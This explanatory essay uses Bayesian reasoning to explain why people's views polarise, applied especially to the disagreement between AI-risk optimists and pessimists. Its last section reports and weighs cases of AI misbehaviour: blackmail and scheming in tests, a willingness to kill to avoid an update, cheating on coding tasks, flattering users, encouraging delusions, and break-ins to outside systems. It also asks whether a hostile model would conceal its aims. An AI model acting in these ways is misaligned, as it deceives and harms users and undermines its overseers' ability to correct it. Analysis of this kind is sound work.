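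Suppose, using invented numbers, that cholesterol is high in 90% of patients with disease 1 and low blood sugar or disease 2 and high blood sugar, and in 10% of patients with the other two combinations. Both doctors know these figures. Dr A thinks there is an 80% chance that the patient's blood sugar is low, so she expects high cholesterol with probability 74% under disease 1 and 26% under disease 2. Dr B thinks there is an 80% chance that it is high, so Dr B's probabilities are 26% and 74%. If Dr A began at 60% for disease 1 and Dr B at 40%, a high cholesterol result moves them to 81% and 19%.

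Jern and colleagues examined how a hypothesis, a finding and one background factor can depend on one another, assuming that people agree on these dependencies and differ only in their priors. One finding can move two people in opposite directions if the background factor has a separate route to the finding, as blood sugar has to the cholesterol result, but not if the factor can affect the finding only through the hypothesis. The dependencies that let people move apart also let them move towards each other from opposite sides, so anyone who thinks such convergence can be rational must allow that divergence can be too. In simulations for *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), Jern, Chang and Kemp found polarisation relatively common in the Bayesian models they considered.

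Political disagreements often have a similar structure. When a policy fails, some citizens want to reverse it and others want a stronger version of it. Dixit and Weibull (2006), in *Political Polarization*, explain this split without assuming that anyone is irrational. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, imagine a large country deciding whether to help rebels against a foreign dictator. Some citizens have come to think badly of the dictator and others think he is fairly moderate, but they all hear the same news about the rebels and agree about what the rebels are like. As they learn this more precisely, the first group becomes more certain that the rebels would be an improvement, and the second that they would be worse.

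Andreoni and Mylovanov reproduced this pattern with 48 students and four urns. Each urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of black and white balls, and in each compartment one colour outnumbered the other by three to one. The urns were grouped into two pairs, and students bet on which pair an urn belonged to, which they could work out only by knowing the majority colour in both compartments. Each student saw one private draw from the red and green compartment, which by itself gave no reason to prefer either pair. They then watched 14 public draws. When all 14 came from the black and white compartment, disagreement between students with different private draws tended to grow. In theory, the gap between the probabilities that two such students assign to a pair rises from zero towards 50 percentage points, because both become sure of the black and white majority while one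 remains 75% confident that red outnumbers green and the other 75% confident of the reverse.

Rational people can diverge in this way only within limits. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, cites a proof by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that when two people agree on the likelihoods and disagree about a single quantity with finitely many possible values, no public signal can shift the whole of one person's probability distribution upwards and the whole of the other's downwards. Dixit and Weibull's examples are consistent with this result, because only the averages of the two distributions move apart.

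Danenberg shows that with two quantities, the distributions can diverge on both at once. In Danenberg's example, a liberal thinks the liberal policy is 62.5% likely to be best on the economy and 62.5% likely to be best on immigration, while a conservative puts each probability at 37.5%. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The liberal's probability rises to 75% on each issue and the conservative's falls to 25%. They can stay polarised even after an endless series of such signals, but only if some false state of the world fits the evidence exactly as well as the true one. This kind of permanent polarisation therefore also requires the identification problem.

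### Telling rational polarisation from motivated reasoning

Psychologists have often explained polarisation as motivated reasoning, in which people interpret information to reach the conclusions they want to be true. In the best-known study, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of their original views, which Lord and colleagues attributed to biased processing.

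Jern and colleagues offer an alternative explanation, that readers may assume most experts disagree with them and researchers tend to find what they already believe. A supporter of the death penalty who thinks most researchers oppose it would expect a study against it whatever the truth, and so learn little from one. A study in favour would be more surprising and would teach them more. The reverse would hold for an opponent who thinks most researchers support it. This account shows that the result does not by itself prove irrationality, but it does not establish that the readers reasoned this way. *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2013) gives two explanations of why balanced information can divide people, one of which is also Bayesian.

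A rational observer must be open to moving the other way. Had the cholesterol result been normal, Dr A would have fallen from 60% to about 35%, and Dr B would have risen from 40% to about 65%. Dr A thought a high result slightly more likely than a normal one, and the average of her two possible posteriors, weighted by the chance of each result, is the 60% she started with. A doctor who grew more confident in disease 1 after either result would be breaking Bayes' rule. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that under standard Bayesian assumptions, people's current opinion must match their estimate of their future rational opinion. Differences in background beliefs therefore cannot make it rational to polarise in a direction one could have predicted. Dorst thinks people do this all the time and defends it as rational, but he has to reject the standard assumptions to do so.

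Expecting lasting disagreement, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, passes this test. Ines, who is at 67%, thinks she has about a two-thirds chance of ending near 100% and about a one-third chance of ending near 0%, which averages to 67%. She can predict that she and Karl will move apart, but not which way she will move.

### When shared knowledge of the signals restores agreement

The main objection to the model is that people can find out how signals arise, and will agree once they share that knowledge. Savage's theorem supports this objection when both observers know the exact rate in each state and the rates differ. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. If both observers are certain that a-signals are in the majority in state A and in the minority in state B, they will expect to learn the truth and to agree, even if their guesses about the size of the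 majority differ. Similarly, if Ines and Karl were both certain that a deception rate above 5% occurs only if misalignment is the default, the 10% rate would settle their dispute.

Observers can read the signals in the same way and still disagree. If Ines and Karl both used her densities of 0.1 and 2.0, each would multiply their odds by 0.05. Someone who began at 25% would end at 1.6%, and someone who began at 0.1% would end at 0.005%, so their odds would differ by the same ratio as before. Shared curves bring people close together only if the curves are also concentrated enough to make the Bayes factor very large or very small.

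Observers who are certain how often a signal can appear in each state, but disagree about those ranges, can even become certain of opposite states. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, both observers are sure that a-signals make up at least 75% of signals in state A. One is sure that they make up at most 25% in state B, and the other is sure of a much lower limit, say 1%. If a-signals make up 24.5% of signals in the long run, the observer with the 25% limit becomes certain of B. The observer with the 1% limit believes that neither state should produce that frequency, but that it is less improbable if the true rate is 75% than if it is 1%, and so becomes certain of A.

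Acemoglu and colleagues add that the certainty needed for agreement can be unreasonable. Suppose an observer is sure that the rate of a-signals is either 75% or 25%, and then sees 10,000 signals, of which 60% are a-signals. The a-signals outnumber the b-signals by 2,000, and each extra a-signal multiplies the odds of A by 3. The observer becomes all but certain of A and keeps forecasting a rate of 75%, although neither rate could plausibly have produced this result. Most people would question their assumptions well before that point, and agreement can fail once they do.

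The objection holds when people have good reason to be certain what range of frequencies each hypothesis allows, and the ranges do not overlap. A medical laboratory can come close to having such reason by running trials on patients whose conditions are known, but not by collecting more results from patients whose conditions are unknown.

The urn experiment tested the remedy directly. In half of the sets the public draws came from both compartments, so everyone could learn about the part of the urn that their private draw had concerned, and disagreement declined as the draws went on. Andreoni and Mylovanov also tried an indirect remedy, showing the students the total of all earlier bets at the end of every set. Rational players who trusted one another's rationality could have used that total to work out what the others had seen, but disagreement survived in 9 of the 24 sets. On average the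 students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's. Most of this difference came from about a fifth of the students, who had strongly preferred one pair after a single private draw, without any reason to, and then almost ignored everyone else's bets.

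## Why rising AI capability hardly separates optimists from pessimists

Much of the public evidence about AI concerns what it can do, such as test scores, mathematics medals and programming tasks that defeated earlier systems. There is a short argument that this evidence will leave optimists and pessimists about as far apart as before:

1. Both camps expect AI to become very powerful this century.
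2. A finding that both camps expected has a Bayes factor near 1 for both.
3. Results that show AI becoming very powerful will therefore barely move either camp's estimate of the risk.

The first premise rests on the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 90% among optimists and 88% among pessimists. By the end of the institute's study, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among optimists and 20% among pessimists.

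The second premise needs one qualification, because a finding that people expected can still lower their estimates a great deal, although it cannot raise them much. After a finding, a person's probability of catastrophe is the probability they had given to the catastrophe and the finding together, divided by the probability they had given to the finding. The first number cannot exceed their old probability of catastrophe, so a finding they thought 88% likely can multiply that probability by at most 1 ÷ 0.88, or 1.14. Learning for certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 would raise the estimate of someone with the pessimists' median figures from 20% to at most 22.7%, and that of someone with the optimists' figures from 0.12% to at most 0.13%.

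A stall would have a much larger effect. If both people learned that no such AI would arrive by 2100, and both think that a catastrophe requires it, their estimates of the risk this century would drop to zero and they would no longer disagree about it. Each gives a stall only about a 10% chance.

### How much the camps agree about future AI

Forecasters outside that small study also agree more about AI's abilities than about its dangers. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-run forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and the superforecasters at 0.38%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed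 significantly more about nearer-term AI developments, although the AI experts generally expected AI to reach certain benchmarks somewhat sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round from April and May 2026, in which respondents estimated the probability that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median of 80%. If such agreement occurs, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

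In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised not to find any. One side had written *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows within the year. The other side included Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In their joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups said that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark that the leading companies cited for their 2025 models. They also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. So neither a record score nor an embarrassing mistake would do much to favour one side.

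But the two groups interpret the scores differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks measure real work poorly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that scores overstate usefulness, but by less, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, people who made similar forecasts also gave very different reasons for them. Some attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring.

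Optimists and pessimists who agree about 2100 still disagree about what will happen after AI passes the threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of the two camps, some optimists thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people even once AI could do most cognitive work, or that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answer was 2045 among pessimists and 2450 among optimists.

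The argument from shared expectations has a real weakness, because some of the disagreement about risk this century is about when harm would come. The optimists' median probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, close to the pessimists' 40%, although the question included outcomes milder than extinction. Evidence that AI was moving quickly from matching people to far surpassing them could lead optimists to move some of the risk they had placed in later centuries into this one. Evidence showing only that AI will match people by 2100 would not do this.

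### What capability sceptics should learn

The argument also fails for capability sceptics, who never accepted its first premise. Suppose a sceptic thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 2%. Results that convinced the sceptic that powerful AI was coming would raise this estimate to 20%, the same as the median pessimist's. Those results would have a Bayes factor of about 12.

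Another sceptic might also give powerful AI a 10% chance but think it would cause a catastrophe in only one case out of 750. The same results would raise this person's risk estimate from 0.013% to 0.13%. This sceptic would have been just as wrong about capability and corrected the mistake just as fully, but would end up as an optimist who expects people to manage powerful AI. We can predict how far capability results will move a sceptic's risk estimate only by asking what the sceptic would believe if the results came in, and many people who expect AI to stall have never had to answer that question.

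Forecasts from the 2022 tournament show how well people with low expectations of AI predicted its progress. From June to October that year, 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive argument. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI results that later occurred.

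| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
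| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

AI advanced faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The last column gives each result's Bayes factor in favour of the experts as forecasters of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65. But they are far from independent, since one general surprise about language models could account for all four, and the combined factor might then be little more than 3. Either figure is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but not a Bayes factor for catastrophe, because someone could foresee all four scores and still think that people will keep AI under control.

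The superforecasters had no such disadvantage on the tournament's other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. A habit of expecting slow change would have made a forecaster more accurate about hydrogen but less accurate about AI.

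Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

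The institute also looked for a link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither side can cite the tournament to show that better forecasters share its level of worry. The result is a weak test of whether people who are right about AI in particular worry more, because the accuracy scores also cover forecasts about energy and weapons, and many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

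By 2026 the difference over capability had disappeared or reversed. In the LEAP round of April and May, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected this by 2030. The two groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were almost identical, at 3.5 and 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The comparison with 2022 is rough because the participants were different, but the result fits what the theorems predict for a question with frequent and unambiguous answers.

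### Faster progress as evidence of danger

This section has so far considered only whether powerful AI arrives, but people on both sides think that the speed of its arrival also matters. If faster arrival is more dangerous, rapid progress is more probable in futures that end in catastrophe than in those that don't. A capability result that shows rapid progress can then raise the risk estimate of someone who never doubted that powerful AI would come.

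The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives figures for this effect from a LEAP round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030.

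The estimates for the two scenarios differ by a factor of about 12 for 2030 and 5 for the later dates. Rapid progress presumably accounts for some of the early difference by bringing danger forward, but if that were its only effect, the two figures for 2100 should be much closer. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters explained that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow to that size, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

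Calculating a Bayes factor from the 2% and 10% also requires the probability of rapid progress. If that probability is 25% and every other future counts as slow, then 250 of 1,000 possible futures are rapid and 750 are slow. Catastrophe occurs in 25 of the rapid futures and 15 of the slow ones. Progress is therefore rapid in 25 of the 40 futures with a catastrophe, or 62.5%, and in 225 of the 960 without one, or 23.4%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.7.

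Applying this factor to the two camps' final medians would raise the optimists' from 0.12% to about 0.3% and the pessimists' from 20% to 40%. The gap would double from 20 to 40 percentage points, but the pessimists' odds would still be about 208 times the optimists'. This is only an illustration, because the two camps estimated the chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse, while the LEAP experts estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity would die.

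The 25% is also an assumption. It is close to a figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, in which the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a rapid scenario. That figure is a predicted share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert would answer 23% whether they were certain of that share or only thought it the best guess. The institute originally presented the figure as a probability and changed its wording after readers pointed out the difference.

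Other assumptions give other factors, as the table shows.

| Probability of rapid progress beforehand | Bayes factor if it happens | Someone at 0.12% moves to | Someone at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 0.46% | 49% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 0.32% | 40% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.21% | 30% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.13% | 22% |

The calculation also leaves out futures between slow and rapid. If half of all futures were moderate and carried a 5% risk, with the rest split evenly between slow and rapid, the factor for rapid progress would fall from 2.7 to 1.9.

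People who expect rapid progress learn little about risk when it comes, because their estimates already allow for it. Suppose the pessimist had given rapid progress a 90% probability and the optimist 10%. When it came, the pessimist's risk estimate would rise from 20% to about 22% and the optimist's from 0.12% to 0.46%. Their odds would converge, differing by a factor of about 59 instead of 208, though the gap in percentage points would grow slightly. Raising the optimist's estimate to 20% would take a finding with a Bayes factor of 208. If the risk is 2% without rapid progress and 10% with it, rapid progress cannot provide a Bayes factor above 5.4, however unexpected it is.

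Faster progress is therefore evidence of danger by the forecasters' own likelihoods, and an optimist who accepts them should worry more when it occurs. But this evidence is too weak to settle the dispute, and it cannot accumulate like repeated coin tosses, because once everyone agrees that progress is rapid, the next impressive model mostly confirms what they already know.

### How each camp read the results of 2025 and 2026

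When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disappointed many people, and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that disappointment with a release should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They expect slow adoption to hold back AI's effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they give both kinds of news a Bayes factor of 1.

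That is easier to defend for AI's economic effects than for its safety, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as largely separate matters. A better model does not by itself shorten a hospital's procurement process or repeal a regulation. On safety, they argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving it the goals its developers intend, and that this does not look particularly hard. That may well depend on how capable the AI is. In the Asterisk statement, the *AI 2027* authors accept that other forms of control can help with weaker systems but expect them to fail as AI becomes superhuman. If they are right, a large enough gain in capability would count against the safety half of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI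 systems.

Fourteen months later, after rapid progress, Kapoor and colleagues set out largely the same position. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they have not changed their minds about what limits the effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Unlike some people who make this observation, they want to ask how testing itself could become faster. They also announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

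Kapoor and colleagues' reading of the evidence depends on a distinction between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended tasks. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use the first kind, and the group agrees that AI has improved rapidly at these, but it sees a widening gap between the two. In their first trials, they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. People who accept the distinction will discount high scores on checkable problems, while people who think that skill at those problems soon carries over to open-ended ones will not. The group plans to repeat the trials with better models, which could show that the distinction is wrong.

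On the same day, 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, announced a drastic change in its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% probability to a speed-up that large by November.

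All of them now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those humans were the best in the world. Previously, the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

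The group had already moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared, three of its authors had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. By the time of the joint statement in November 2025, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change.

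These forecasters revised their views in response to capability evidence, and nearly all the revisions were to dates. Lifland and colleagues go on to call for an urgent pause or slowdown, but that call depends on a further claim, that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. METR's estimate bears on that claim only by shortening the time left for alignment research. Readers who already thought alignment was unsolved and necessary will find the new date alarming, but those who think control without alignment is enough could accept the factor of 1.7 and the dates that follow from it and still see no reason to expect a catastrophe.

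### When, how large and how it ends

A capability result can change a person's view of when powerful AI will come, how large its effects will be, and whether it will end in catastrophe, but it is usually most informative about the date. The size of the effects also depends on how quickly people put AI to use, and the chance of catastrophe also depends on whether they can control it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor. Only two chiefly concern what AI can become. They are that strict speed limits govern its progress and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. The others concern how slowly advanced AI will spread, whether control without alignment is sufficient, and how much people should prepare for speculative or distant risks.

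LEAP found that its panel members had, on average, come to expect larger effects from AI. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them where AI would stand by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Examples include credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

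The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 in nine months. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The survey cannot show which events caused the movement, but its direction is consistent with people who had underestimated AI learning from its progress.

The scale ranks a technology's effects regardless of whether they are good or bad, so a catastrophe would score as highly as a cure for every disease. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in the same round about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. The superforecasters had come to expect AI to change society almost as much as the experts did, but they remained more hopeful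 about the result.

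## How the same AI behaviour is counted as evidence for both views

Capability results are mostly evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, while the behaviour of current models seems to bear more directly on whether anyone will be able to control it. Yet optimists and pessimists often cite the same behaviour as evidence for opposite conclusions. The clearest case is a list of six kinds of misbehaviour.

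### Alien drives or human drives

The list comes from If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for their book's website in 2025:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, schemed and resorted to blackmail in tests.
- Nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
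- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users heavily after an update.
- Conversations with chatbots drew some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training leaves a model with a tangle of motives that nobody intended. These "alien drives" match helpfulness in ordinary conditions but diverge from it in others. They argue that this theory predicts the six cases, and that the cases count against the theory, which they attribute to the AI companies, that it is easy to make AIs nice.

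Barnett and colleagues reply that all six cases fit "human drives" better. They explain this only for Grok, noting that Hitler was a real person and an antisemite, but the same reasoning easily extends to the other cases, since people also blackmail to keep their positions, cheat on tests and flatter those who can reward them.

Both claims can be true because each compares alien drives with a different hypothesis. The table gives invented likelihoods for someone who accepts both claims and starts out thinking the three hypotheses equally probable.

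| Hypothesis | Probability of cases like these if it is true | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 30% | 33.3% | 24.4% |
| Human-like drives | 90% | 33.3% | 73.2% |
| AIs are easy to make nice | 3% | 33.3% | 2.4% |

The cases favour alien drives over easy niceness by a factor of 10, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but they also favour human-like drives over alien ones by a factor of 3, as Barnett and colleagues say. Overall, the probability of alien drives falls.

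The six cases should raise or lower this person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depending on how dangerous human-like drives would be in a very powerful AI. Suppose the risk is 50% if AIs have alien drives and 1% if they are easy to make nice. If human-like drives carry a 10% risk, the cases lower the overall estimate slightly, from 20.3% to 19.5%. If human-like drives carry a 40% risk, the cases raise it from 30.3% to 41.5%.

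Barnett and colleagues think human-like drives in an AI would be fairly safe. Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, and Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. One reader replied, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay, that a single superintelligent human would also be very dangerous because their preferences would differ from everyone else's. S.K., in a point-by-point commentary on the essay, adds that one such human could not destroy humanity and then rebuild civilisation alone, whereas AIs would be better than people at acting together.

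Alien drives might also be less dangerous than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that AIs with alien motives could still be reliable enough for real use, even in conditions unlike their training. But its author thinks that relying on such AIs to turn down chances to seize power would be extremely dangerous once they are smarter than people. So people who agreed on whether the drives were alien or human could still disagree about the risk.

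### What would decide between them

Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, so its misbehaviour will tend to look human whatever its underlying drives. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to discount a model's friendly talk, writing that a model that plays a grizzled sea captain does not turn into one. By the same reasoning, a model that plays Hitler need not have human motives, which weakens the reply by Barnett and colleagues. But this reasoning also weakens the argument they were replying to, because a role that a model learned from human writing is poor evidence of an alien drive.

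S.K. notes that Grok posed as a Nazi after its operators had merely told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction in this way. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how often people given the same instructions do the same thing, not just whether any human has ever done it.

Some behaviour outside the six cases is harder to trace to human drives. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe conversations between models that descend into gibberish, and a model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K. mentions a version of ChatGPT that became fixated on spirals. These are better candidates for alien drives, though some may be errors that reflect no drive.

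The cases of psychosis raise the same doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them. They speculate that the model may lose track of what it knows many hours into a conversation, or that it may be pursuing something other than the user's good, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction. If the first explanation is right, a more capable model should behave better without any change in its motives, but if the second is right, greater capability could make the behaviour worse. Researchers could test the explanations by checking whether the behaviour continues in models that demonstrably keep track of the relevant knowledge.

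The number of bad cases also depends on how hard people look for them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Claude dominates their list because Anthropic is the only company that sets up the relevant laboratory tests. If a fundamentally decent model misbehaves in one scenario in a thousand, testers who try 5,000 independent scenarios have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one bad case. Finding one would therefore barely count against the model, but the rate of bad cases could count for or against it. Barnett and colleagues say that the rate is low. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that models are helpful to most users most of the time, but they think only the unusual cases can reveal the underlying drives. The rate can't settle anything unless both sides say what rate they expect in scenarios chosen beforehand.

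Fixing a model's bad behaviour does not settle the disagreement either. Anthropic believed that the finished version of Claude Opus 4 behaved roughly like other models on the market, although extreme actions, though rare, were more common than in its predecessors. Barnett and colleagues regard such fixes as the way developers make AI safe. In a remark that S.K. quotes, Yudkowsky thought companies had a decent chance of getting AI-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Since he already thought such patches might well work, and thinks they would leave the AI's drives unchanged, their success would not reassure him.

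### Does friendly behaviour count?

Pessimists also need to explain why most of what models do is neither strange nor harmful. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Each motive would produce a red barn, so the barn is not evidence for one over another (a Bayes factor of 1). The same identification problem applies to chatbots, because developers train them until they sound friendly, and they would sound friendly whatever motives the training had produced.

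They support the argument with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and they did reproduce, but people later invented contraception, and few men donate to sperm banks. Barnett and colleagues think the analogy fails because evolution can act only on the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They compare training to an upbringing, since people raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. S.K. counters that people raised to condemn extramarital sex often have it anyway.

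If Barnett and colleagues are right about training, friendly motives were probable before anyone observed the finished model. This is a claim about the prior, so it would hold even if a model's friendly talk were no evidence of its motives. They also make an argument about likelihoods. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, often giving it new tools, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. If models were hiding hostility, some of it should have shown by now.

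The strength of this argument depends on how often a hostile model would noticeably give itself away. If it did so once in 100 million conversations, a billion conversations would contain ten such lapses on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. A clean record would then be very strong evidence against hostility. But if the model gave itself away only once in 100 billion conversations, there would be a 99% chance of a clean record anyway, so a clean record would be almost no evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 1.01. Both calculations assume that the conversations are independent, which they are not, because they all involve copies of the same model.

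S.K. argues that we should expect few lapses because no current model could survive without people or take over from them, so it would gain nothing by attacking. However, the six cases suggest that current models are bad at hiding things. Models that have failed to conceal cheating and flattery would have to conceal a plan for mass murder almost perfectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for one kind of lapse in roughly 481 million transcripts, which found four break-ins to outside systems and nothing else as severe. The search looked first for signs of internet access, so it could have missed plans that never involved the internet.

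The clean record is good evidence that clumsy models are not conspiring, but the barn argument does not depend on a conspiracy. The same human drives led to smaller families once contraception was available, though earlier generations had not been hiding a wish for them. If AI is like this, a model can be sincere today and still become dangerous when it is more capable and has new options. It would have no secret to reveal now, so a billion good conversations would be little evidence of how it will behave later.

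Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. Even if most conceivable motives for sharing cookies aren't generous, a poisoning plot is implausible without specific evidence of malice. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that most possible goals behind friendly role-play would end badly if an AI pursued them hard, because counting possible goals does not show how probable each one is.

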